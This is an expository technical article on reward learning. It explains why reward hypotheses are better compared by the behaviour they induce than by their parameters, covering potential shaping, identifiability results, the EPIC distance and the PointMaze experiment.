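# Measuring diversity among reward hypotheses by behaviour rather than by parameters

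## Reward hypotheses and three ways they can differ

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from how they act, or from what they say is better, instead of using an objective that an engineer writes by hand. It infers a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes. The evidence rarely singles out one reward function, so many systems keep several candidates, and someone then has to judge how far apart the candidates are. The distance between their parameters, the numbers that specify them, is an obvious but poor measure. Candidates with very different parameters can make an agent act in exactly the same way, and candidates whose parameters agree to the first decimal place can send it in opposite directions.

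### Policies, returns and regret

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. Its expected return is the average discounted sum of rewards along the paths it produces:

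$$G_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma\,R(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\cdots\big]$$

An optimal policy $\pi^*_R$ has the highest expected return that the environment allows. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is how far it falls short of that return, $G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi)$. In reward learning, the interesting case is when the policy is chosen using one reward function and its regret is measured using another.

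Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way: it starts from demonstrations by an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A second route uses comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function $\hat r$ on the assumption that

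$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{\exp\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}{\exp\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})+\exp\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}$$

so that a wider gap in summed reward means a more predictable answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians had long used to turn pairwise choices into scores.

### Why the evidence leaves several hypotheses standing

Neither route identifies a single reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) mentions the extreme case, a reward function that gives zero to everything. Every policy is optimal under it, so it explains any demonstration.

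More data helps narrow down the reward function, but some ambiguity can remain even with infinite data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this remaining ambiguity. Demonstrations cannot separate two reward functions that lead the expert to act identically, and comparisons cannot separate two that produce the same preferences over paths.

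Comparisons miss some important differences between reward hypotheses. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of adding a constant, say +1, to the reward for every step. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But in a task that ends when the agent reaches its goal, the bonus can make never reaching the goal more rewarding than reaching it.

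Whether leftover ambiguity does any harm depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and colleagues let $f$ map a reward function to the data it would generate, and $g$ map it to whatever the user wants to compute, such as an optimal policy in some environment. The data suffice if $f(R')=f(R^*)$ always implies $g(R')=g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function and $R'$ the learned one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the inferred preferences need not be the real ones if the goal is only to imitate an expert, but they must be if the goal is to learn what the expert values.

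*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) makes the distinction that matters most for comparing reward hypotheses, which is whether a difference between them changes the optimal policy. Some differences never do, such as a change of scale or potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. Many other differences do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached.

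### A robot with three destinations

A toy case shows both kinds of difference. A robot must go to one of three destinations, A, B or C, and collects a reward on arrival. So far a person has told it only that A is better than C, and at least four reward hypotheses are consistent with this. All three destinations are open in the training environment, but A is closed in a second environment.

| Hypothesis | Values of A, B, C | Choice in training | Choice with A closed |
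|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 10, 8, 0 | A | B |
| H2 | 20, 16, 0 | A | B |
| H3 | 10, 0, 8 | A | C |
| H4 | 8, 10, 0 | B | B |

H1 and H3 come from an example by Gleave and colleagues, in which the user prefers A to B and B to C (H1), but the agent has learned to rank C above B (H3). The error is invisible while A is open, because the agent correctly goes there. If A is closed, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred destination. H2 is H1 doubled, so a robot that maximises either one will make the same choices in any environment. H4 swaps the top two destinations, so if H1 is true, a robot that maximises H4 will make a visible mistake on its first trip by going to B instead of A.

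### Ensembles and posteriors

One way for a system to hold hypotheses like these is an ensemble, a finite set of separately trained reward functions. With neural networks, this usually means training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give five as a common size, with diminishing returns beyond it and computation that grows in proportion to the number of members. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) treats reward ensembles as standard practice in learning from preferences, and gives the agent the mean of the members' outputs.

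A posterior is a probability distribution over reward hypotheses once the evidence is in. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior $P(R)$ and assume that the expert's chance of picking an action grows exponentially with $Q^*(s,a,R)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Normalised over the available actions, as in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), the rule gives

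$$P(R\mid\text{demonstrations})\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*(s_i,b,R)\big)}$$

where $\alpha$ stands for confidence in the expert's competence.

In the robot example, suppose the four hypotheses start equally likely, $\alpha=1$, and a person makes ten trips in the training environment, all to A. The probability of H4 then drops below one in a billion. H2 rises to about 60%, because its wider gaps make ten trips without a mistake more likely. H1 and H3 remain exactly equal, at about 20% each. The demonstrations have therefore changed the relative probability of H1 and H2, although the robot would make the same choices under both. They have not helped separate H1 from H3, which lead to different choices as soon as A closes. A less careful demonstrator would help, since under this model a single mistaken trip to B would favour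 H1 over H3 by a factor of about 3,000.

The posterior is cleaner in theory, but nobody can compute it exactly outside small problems. *MAVRL* (2026), which combines several kinds of human feedback in one Bayesian model, calls exact inference generally intractable and uses an approximation. Many researchers use an ensemble as the approximation, as *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) does. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) objects that the members are not guaranteed to be samples from the right distribution. Agreement among four of five members therefore does not imply an 80% probability.

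Gillis and Trappenberg report that the common variational methods, which approximate the true posterior with a simple distribution, concentrate around a single solution and so understate the uncertainty. They find that independently trained networks tend to reach different solutions, so an ensemble of them, though more makeshift, can cover a broader range of hypotheses. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) combines the two approaches. It trains 20 reward heads (small output networks on top of a shared model) and a second network that sets each head's weight case by case.

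### What people want the diversity for

One purpose is to find out what the evidence has not yet settled. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained an ensemble of language-model reward heads on the same data and found that they gave different scores to the same answers to the same prompts, on test sets that covered chat, safety and reasoning. A single reward model would have given only one score per answer, with no sign of this disagreement.

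Another purpose is caution. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method against two simple pessimistic rules, which score each option by the lowest value any member gives it or by the mean minus the standard deviation. Under the lowest-value rule, the robot picks A in training because A is worth at least 8 on all four hypotheses. When A is closed, B and C both score 0, and the tie is a reasonable sign that the robot does not know enough to choose safely. If H3 is dropped, the worst case for B rises to 8 and the robot goes to B with no sign of doubt, although nothing the person told it rules H3 out. The robot gets no protection from the apparent spread of the remaining three hypotheses, which arises because H2's numbers are about twice the size of the others.

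The same worry applies to systems that deliberately explore where they are uncertain. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) adds a reward bonus to encourage the agent to explore states where ensemble members disagree, but warns that the members' predictions can become similar over time unless training resets some of the members.

The third purpose is to choose queries, the questions to put to people. Human answers are expensive, so in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) argue that a learner should ask questions that distinguish between the policies that might still be optimal. Asking the person whether A is worth 10 or 20 would separate H1 from H2 but would not change what the robot does. Asking whether they prefer B or C would separate H1 from H3.

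For all of these purposes the useful differences are differences in what the agent would do.

### Parameters, reward functions, behaviour

Two reward hypotheses can differ in their parameters, in the reward functions those parameters encode, or in the behaviour that results when an agent optimises them. Parameter space contains the numbers that specify a hypothesis, such as feature weights in a simple model or network weights in a large one. Behaviour space contains what an agent would do in a stated set of environments if it optimised the hypothesis. The map from parameters to reward functions is many-to-one, as is the map from reward functions to behaviour.

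The first map is easiest to see in a neural network. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters but leaves the output the same for every input. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared the angle between the weight vectors of two image classifiers with the share of images they labelled differently. Networks sampled from around a single training run were often far apart in weight space but made very similar predictions. These experiments used classifiers, but reward networks have the same symmetries.

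In the robot example this first map is trivial, because the three values are both the parameters and the reward function. The straight-line distance is still misleading. From H1 it is $\sqrt{10^2+8^2}\approx 12.8$ to H2, $\sqrt{8^2+8^2}\approx 11.3$ to H3 and $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx 2.8$ to H4. Yet H2, the farthest, never changes what the robot does, and H4, the nearest, is the only one that changes it in training.

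This distance has two separate faults. First, rescaling the rewards increases it without changing the robot's choice, as with H2. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, is designed to remove such differences before comparing reward functions. Second, the choice depends only on which option has the highest value, so a tiny change near a tie can flip it. Values of (10, 9.99, 0) and (9.99, 10, 0) are about 0.014 apart but send the robot to different places. Arora and Doshi note both problems with comparing reward functions directly, since rescaling preserves an optimal policy and two functions that agree almost everywhere can still produce considerably different behaviour.

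The behavioural comparison also works for real systems, which rarely have only three options. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared the eight language-model reward functions in an ensemble without comparing their weights. It generated 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts, then compared how the reward functions ranked the answers and which answer each put first.

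Unlike parameters, behaviour depends on the environment. H1 and H3 agree while A is open and disagree once it closes, whereas H1 and H4 disagree while A is open and agree once it closes. We therefore can't say how far apart two hypotheses are in behaviour without specifying the environment in which the agent will act.

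## When different reward functions produce the same behaviour

In the robot example, H2 is H1 doubled, so the two lead to the same choices in every environment. Doubling is the simplest of three changes that preserve a reward function's ranking of policies, even when they greatly change the function itself. The other two are potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of these changes, so these are the only differences a behavioural measure can ignore there.

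### Scaling and shaping

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant $c>0$. This also multiplies every policy's expected return by $c$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative constant would reverse the ranking, and zero would give every policy the same expected return.

Potential shaping takes more explaining. It starts from a potential, a function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, and changes the reward to

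$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping adds to the reward the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) made this a standard tool, although Porteus had published a similar result in 1975, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025).

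To see why shaping is harmless, add up the extra terms along a path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) do in *Calculus on MDPs*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each state in the middle of the path adds two terms to the return, and they cancel. For $s_1$, the step in contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the step out contributes $-\Phi(s_1)$, which discounting turns into $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The same happens at $s_2$, $s_3$ and so on, so only the terms for the two ends remain. When $\gamma<1$ and the potential is bounded, the term for the far end shrinks to zero as the path's length goes to infinity, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

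With a discount of 0.9 and a potential of 100 at B and 0 everywhere else, a robot that arrives at B gains $0.9\times100-0=90$. When it leaves, it loses $100-0.9\times0=100$, but one step later, so the loss counts as 90 at the moment of arrival and cancels the gain. The robot can't keep the bonus by staying at B either, because it loses $100-0.9\times100=10$ on every later step, and the discounted sum of those losses is also 90. A robot that starts at B loses a discounted total of 100 whatever it does, either all at once by leaving or gradually by staying.

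The argument can fail when an episode can end. In the robot example, a trip stops on arrival, so the robot would gain 90 for reaching B and no later step would subtract it. Under H1, B would then be worth 98 and A only 10, so the robot would go to the wrong place. Skalse and colleagues prevent this by requiring the potential to be zero at every terminal state, where the episode is over.

The same rule shows when adding +1 to every step, as in the earlier example, is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list a constant shift as a special case of potential shaping. With a discount of 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state produces the +1 shift, since $0.9\times(-10)+10=1$. The shift is therefore harmless in a task that never ends. If the task ends at a goal, the goal would also need a potential of −10, which the rule does not allow, and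 the bonus rewards the agent for not finishing.

Extra rewards that don't come from a potential can badly distort an agent's behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle by rewarding it for driving towards a goal, with no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn $2-1=1$, so an agent that doesn't discount the future does better to loop forever than to reach the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back loses an extra 3, and the loop loses 2 in total, as it did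 without the bonus.

Klassen also goes through the proof that covers chance outcomes. The return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the next reward and whatever follows:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for $Q^*$, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with solution $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The values of all actions in a state drop by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. The return of any fixed policy from $s$ also drops by $\Phi(s)$, so a policy that was within 1 of optimal remains so.

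Shaping affects how easily an agent learns, which is why engineers use it. If $\Phi$ equals the optimal return from each state, an agent can act optimally by maximising the expected immediate shaped reward. Two equivalent reward functions may therefore produce quite different behaviour during training. They are equivalent in how good each policy is under them, and hence in what a successful optimiser ends up doing.

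### Why no other addition is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose an engineer adds a term $F(s,a,s')$ to the reward, and $F$ is not potential shaping. Then some combination of reward function and dynamics exists for which the addition changes the optimal policies. A reward function that is zero everywhere shows why. Every policy is optimal under it, so a safe $F$ has to leave every policy optimal. But an $F$ that isn't shaping gives different totals to two paths from the same starting state, and where the agent can choose between those paths, one of them is now better. (Scaling is no counterexample, because the amount it adds depends on the original reward function.)

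The 1999 proof assumes that nothing is known about the dynamics, so any state might lead to any other. But someone designing rewards for a robot on a grid knows that the robot can't jump across the room, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential shaping is still the only additive change that works for every reward function and all dynamics consistent with what the designer knows, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches.

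When the dynamics are fully known, more changes become harmless.

### Redistribution and the ordering theorem

Next-state redistribution changes how the reward for an action depends on where the action leads, while keeping its average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')\big]\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Suppose an action takes the robot through a left or a right door with equal probability. One reward hypothesis gives a reward of 10 for the left door and 0 for the right. Another gives −990 for the left door and 1,000 for the right. Both average 5, so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to behave differently under them. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a step that cannot happen, because that step has no weight in the average.

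Unlike scaling and shaping, this equivalence depends on the transition probabilities. If the left door becomes slightly more likely, at 60%, the first hypothesis gives an average reward of 6 and the second gives −194. Redistribution also requires a reward function that can depend on the next state, not just on the current state and action.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds a family of distances on this theorem.

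As shown above, positive scaling, shaping and redistribution preserve the order of policies. To prove the converse, we can write a policy's expected return as a sum of rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy takes that step. Two such sums order all policies the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. After rescaling, the reward functions can therefore differ only by changes that shift every policy's return by the same amount, and the only such changes are shaping and redistribution.

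The theorem implies that two hypotheses can differ in hundreds of reward values and still rank every policy identically. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, a table of rewards for every combination of state, action and next state has 400 entries. Because of redistribution, only the 40 averages matter, one for each state and action. Shaping removes another 10 degrees of freedom, one per state. That leaves 30, and their common scale doesn't matter either.

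### Stricter and looser kinds of equivalence

Requiring reward functions to rank all policies in the same order is a strict standard, and many uses need only a weaker one. The robot example, with all three destinations open, includes a case for each level of agreement.

| What two reward functions share | Changes that preserve it | Example (values of A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function itself | None | (10, 8, 0) and itself |
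| The order of all policies | Scaling, shaping, redistribution | (10, 8, 0) and (20, 16, 0) |
| The full set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | (10, 8, 0) and (10, 0, 8) |
| At least one optimal policy | Also changes that create or break ties | (10, 8, 0) and (10, 10, 0) |

Agreement at one level guarantees agreement at all the levels below it in the table. The second and third levels are the ones that matter most in the theory. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which changes keep the set of optimal policies. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, to serve as its new optimal return. Then set the new rewards so that

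$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Nothing limits how far the other actions fall short. H1 could become (10, −1000, 9.99) and the robot would still go to A.

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank nearly all other policies differently. Skalse and Abate later proved that such pairs exist for any dynamics and any discount, unless the environment has a single state and two actions, in which case the only comparison is between those two actions.

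Whether the disagreement matters depends on how good the optimiser is. If an agent always finds an optimal policy, the ranking of the other policies makes no difference. Real training often stops short of the optimum, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. If the robot never learns the route to A, it will go to B under H1 and to C under H3.

Demonstrations may not distinguish between reward functions in the case shown in the bottom row of the table. A person who always goes to A might value A at 10 and B at 8, or might value both at 10 and go to A out of habit, and the demonstrations would be the same. The all-zero reward function also fits them, because it makes every action optimal. To recover the full set of optimal policies, a learner would have to see a demonstrator who takes every optimal action some of the time.

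### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of each common kind. Each kind of data narrows the reward function to an equivalence class specific to that kind.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Differences that remain open | Enough to rank all policies in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of a noisily rational expert, with known noise | Shaping, redistribution | Yes |
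| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Usually not |
| Noisy comparisons of full paths | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least scaling and rewards for impossible steps, sometimes much more | Not always |

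The noisily rational expert in the first row is the one from the earlier posterior formula. Scale is not among that row's open differences because the noise level is known, so the scale can be inferred from the rate of mistakes, as when ten faultless trips to A favoured H2 over H1. If the learner also had to estimate the noise, scale would be an open difference too, because doubling the rewards and halving the parameter $\alpha$ would produce the same choices.

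Noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones because the error rate depends on the size of the difference in reward. Suppose one hypothesis assigns destinations A, B and C rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and another assigns them 10, 1 and 0. A person who never makes mistakes prefers A to B and B to C in both cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a noisy person picks A over B about 88% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second, so enough answers will distinguish the two hypotheses. The difference can change what the robot should do when outcomes depend on chance. If it must choose between going to B and boarding a bus that ends at A or C with equal probability, the bus is worth 5 on average, so the robot should go to B under the first hypothesis but take the bus under the second.

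Clips reveal more than full paths because the terms added by potential shaping do not fully cancel when a path stops early. A clip that ends when the robot reaches B includes the gain of 90 but not the later loss, so shaping changes which clip looks better. However, the result for clips depends on comparing clips of different lengths, including a single step with an empty clip. If all the clips are the same length, the constant bonus discussed earlier cannot be detected.

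Whether the leftover ambiguity is harmless depends on the intended use. Skalse and Abate give a reassuring result for learners that model the expert as noisily rational. With unlimited data, such a learner will rank policies in the right order, provided that the expert really behaves that way and the agent acts in the environment where the learning took place.

The second condition is hard to relax. Shaping cancels only at the discount it was designed for. If the discount is 0.91 instead of 0.9, the robot still gains 90 on arriving at B but now loses 91 on leaving, a net loss of 1 per visit. This loss grows with the size of the potential, which the data don't limit. With a potential of 100,000 at B, the same change in the discount makes each visit lose 1,000, easily enough to change where the robot goes. Redistribution fails in the same way when the dynamics change, as the two doors showed.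 Skalse and Abate prove that for any change of dynamics, even in one state, the class always contains reward functions that are as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows. The same holds for any change of discount, unless the agent's actions have no influence on what happens next.

These are worst-case results. The theorems establish that such reward functions fit the data, but a learner that prefers small or simple rewards might seldom pick one. The agent then depends on that preference for protection, because the data don't rule these reward functions out. The result about dynamics also assumes that rewards can depend on the next state.

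More data of the same kind won't reduce the ambiguity, because the results already assume an unlimited amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces it when each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Within a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so the researchers see more promise in data from several environments.

### Redundant parameters and misleading distances

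Parameters add further redundancy. Swapping hidden units, along with their weights, does not change a network's output, so a single layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Many networks also use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output the same. Any other positive factor works as well as two, so each reward function corresponds to a continuous family of parameter settings.

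Comparing the reward functions directly avoids this redundancy, but the straight-line distance between them can still be too large or too small for the difference in behaviour, as it was with H2 and H4. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that $R$ and $cR$ can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies alike, whereas $\varepsilon R$ and $-\varepsilon R$ can be arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite orders. With H1 as $R$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the values (0.01, 0.008, 0) and (−0.01, −0.008, 0) are only about 0.026 apart, but the robot goes to A, its best destination under H1, with the first and to C, its worst, with the second.

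A distance between reward functions has to remove shaping before it rescales. Dividing each reward function by its length makes $R$ and $cR$ identical and puts $\varepsilon R$ and $-\varepsilon R$ as far apart as possible, which handles both examples but not shaping. Let $F$ be a shaping term with a very large potential. Then $R+F$ and $-R+F$ both consist almost entirely of $F$, so they nearly coincide after division by length, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. Canonicalisation removes the shaping first by replacing each reward function with a fixed representative of its equivalence class.

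## Distances that ignore differences without consequences

Two reward functions separated by even a tiny straight-line distance may differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every ball around a reward function, however small, contains shaped copies of it, because a shaping term shrinks along with its potential. Large potentials produce copies that are arbitrarily far away. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) handles both cases by removing the shaping and then the scale.

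### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues replace the reward for each step with a canonical reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The lower-case letters describe the step itself. $S$ and $S'$ are random states drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and $A$ is a random action drawn from another. The formula takes the reward for the step, adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, and subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$ and the discounted average reward over all steps.

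Shaping changes each of these four terms, and the changes sum to zero. In the table, $m$ is the average potential. The last column uses the example of a step from A to B in a world of three equally likely states, with a discount of 0.9 and a potential of 100 at B and 0 elsewhere.

| Term | What shaping adds | Step from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ | +90 |
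| Plus discounted average for leaving $s'$ | $\gamma^2 m-\gamma\Phi(s')$ | −63 |
| Minus average for leaving $s$ | $-\gamma m+\Phi(s)$ | −30 |
| Minus discounted average over all steps | $-\gamma^2 m+\gamma m$ | +3 |

The middle two terms cancel the potentials of the step's own two states but bring in averages, which the last term removes.

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical reward functions over a coverage distribution, the distribution of steps on which someone chooses to compare them. The distance is

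$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The Pearson distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with another, so the distance ignores differences in scale.

Because of the square root, the formula gives half the straight-line distance between the two canonical reward functions after we shift and rescale each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. EPIC therefore obeys the triangle inequality and is a pseudometric, meaning it behaves like an ordinary distance except that two different reward functions can be at distance zero. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query. If a stand-in that is easier to query is within 0.05 of the true reward function, any learned reward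 function's distance to the stand-in is within 0.05 of its distance to the true one.

### The robot again, with different coverage

We can treat the robot's choice of destination as a single step with a discount of 0. Two of the three averages in the canonical reward then vanish. The third is the mean reward for leaving the start, which is the same whichever destination the robot picks. With A, B and C covered equally, subtracting this mean changes H1's values from (10, 8, 0) to (4, 2, −6). H4's values become (2, 4, −6) and H3's become (4, −6, 2). H1 has a correlation of 0.93 with H4 and −0.14 with H3.

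*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the same shortcut works at any discount if the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. EPIC then requires only the plain correlation of the rewards.

| Destinations covered | H1 to H2 | H1 to H4 | H1 to H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| A and B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

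With full coverage, H2 moves from farthest to nearest, as it should. H4 remains fairly close to H1 even though it sends the robot to B instead of A, which loses 2 out of a possible 10 under H1. H3 is much farther away because its values for both B and C are badly wrong.

The other two rows show how much the distance depends on coverage. H1 and H3 differ only in how they value B and C, and with C left out, their values for A and B rise and fall together. So a distance of zero means only that no difference shows up on the covered steps. Someone who takes the coverage from the robot's past trips, none of which went to C, will conclude that H1 and H3 are equivalent, but the difference will show up when A closes.

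### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret. Let $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ be optimal policies for $R_1$ and $R_2$. Then

$$G_{R_1}(\pi_1^*)-G_{R_1}(\pi_2^*)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

where $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards. The number $K$ carries the main assumption. For every step, $K$ times its probability under the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either optimal policy takes that step at any given time. If the coverage omits a step that one of the policies takes, no $K$ is large enough and the theorem promises nothing. The robot is in this position when A closes and the coverage included only A and B, since the optimal policy for H3 now goes to C.

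EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so the bound applies to any dynamics for which the coverage is adequate, but it is loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage, a discount of 0.9 and rewards that are all 1 or −1, $K$ can be as high as 400, which makes the bound 64,000 times the distance. Regret can't exceed 20 in this case, so the bound adds no information until the distance falls below about 0.0003. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but experiments are needed to determine whether a distance of 0.05 is small enough.

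There is no matching lower bound, and no distance could have one that holds in all environments. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so regret is zero for any pair of reward functions.

### PointMaze and the Mirage reward

In the PointMaze experiment from 2020, a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models on data generated from the true reward: one by regression on reward values, one by preference comparisons, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function and a policy together. They measured each model's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, which were the steps of a random policy, those of an expert, and a mixture in which control switches between the two. They then trained new agents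 on each reward model and scored them by the true reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
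| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC separates the good from the bad among the four learned models under all three distributions, and the separation also holds in the maze that was not used in the measurement. The AIRL rows also show why one good policy is weak evidence for a reward function. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored about −5 in the original maze, close to the expert, but new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards took different steps, and the rewards were wrong for those steps.

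Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. A random policy rarely gets there and an expert has no reason to go, so under either policy's distribution Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned model does. Yet an agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL model. Only the mixture of the two policies reveals the problem, because the expert's steps take the agent around the wall and the random steps then take it off the path.

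Poor coverage can also distort comparisons between ordinary models. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression model's distance rose to 0.71, and one of the AIRL models appeared closer to the true reward, at 0.56. Very broad coverage can fail too. Drawing states and next states independently fills the sample with impossible transitions, and under this sampling Mirage's distance was 0.00006.

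The researchers sensibly advise using a sample that covers all plausible steps. But an optimiser searches for places where the reward is unusually high, and nobody can be sure in advance that the sample includes them. PointMaze was an exception because the researchers knew where the trap was.

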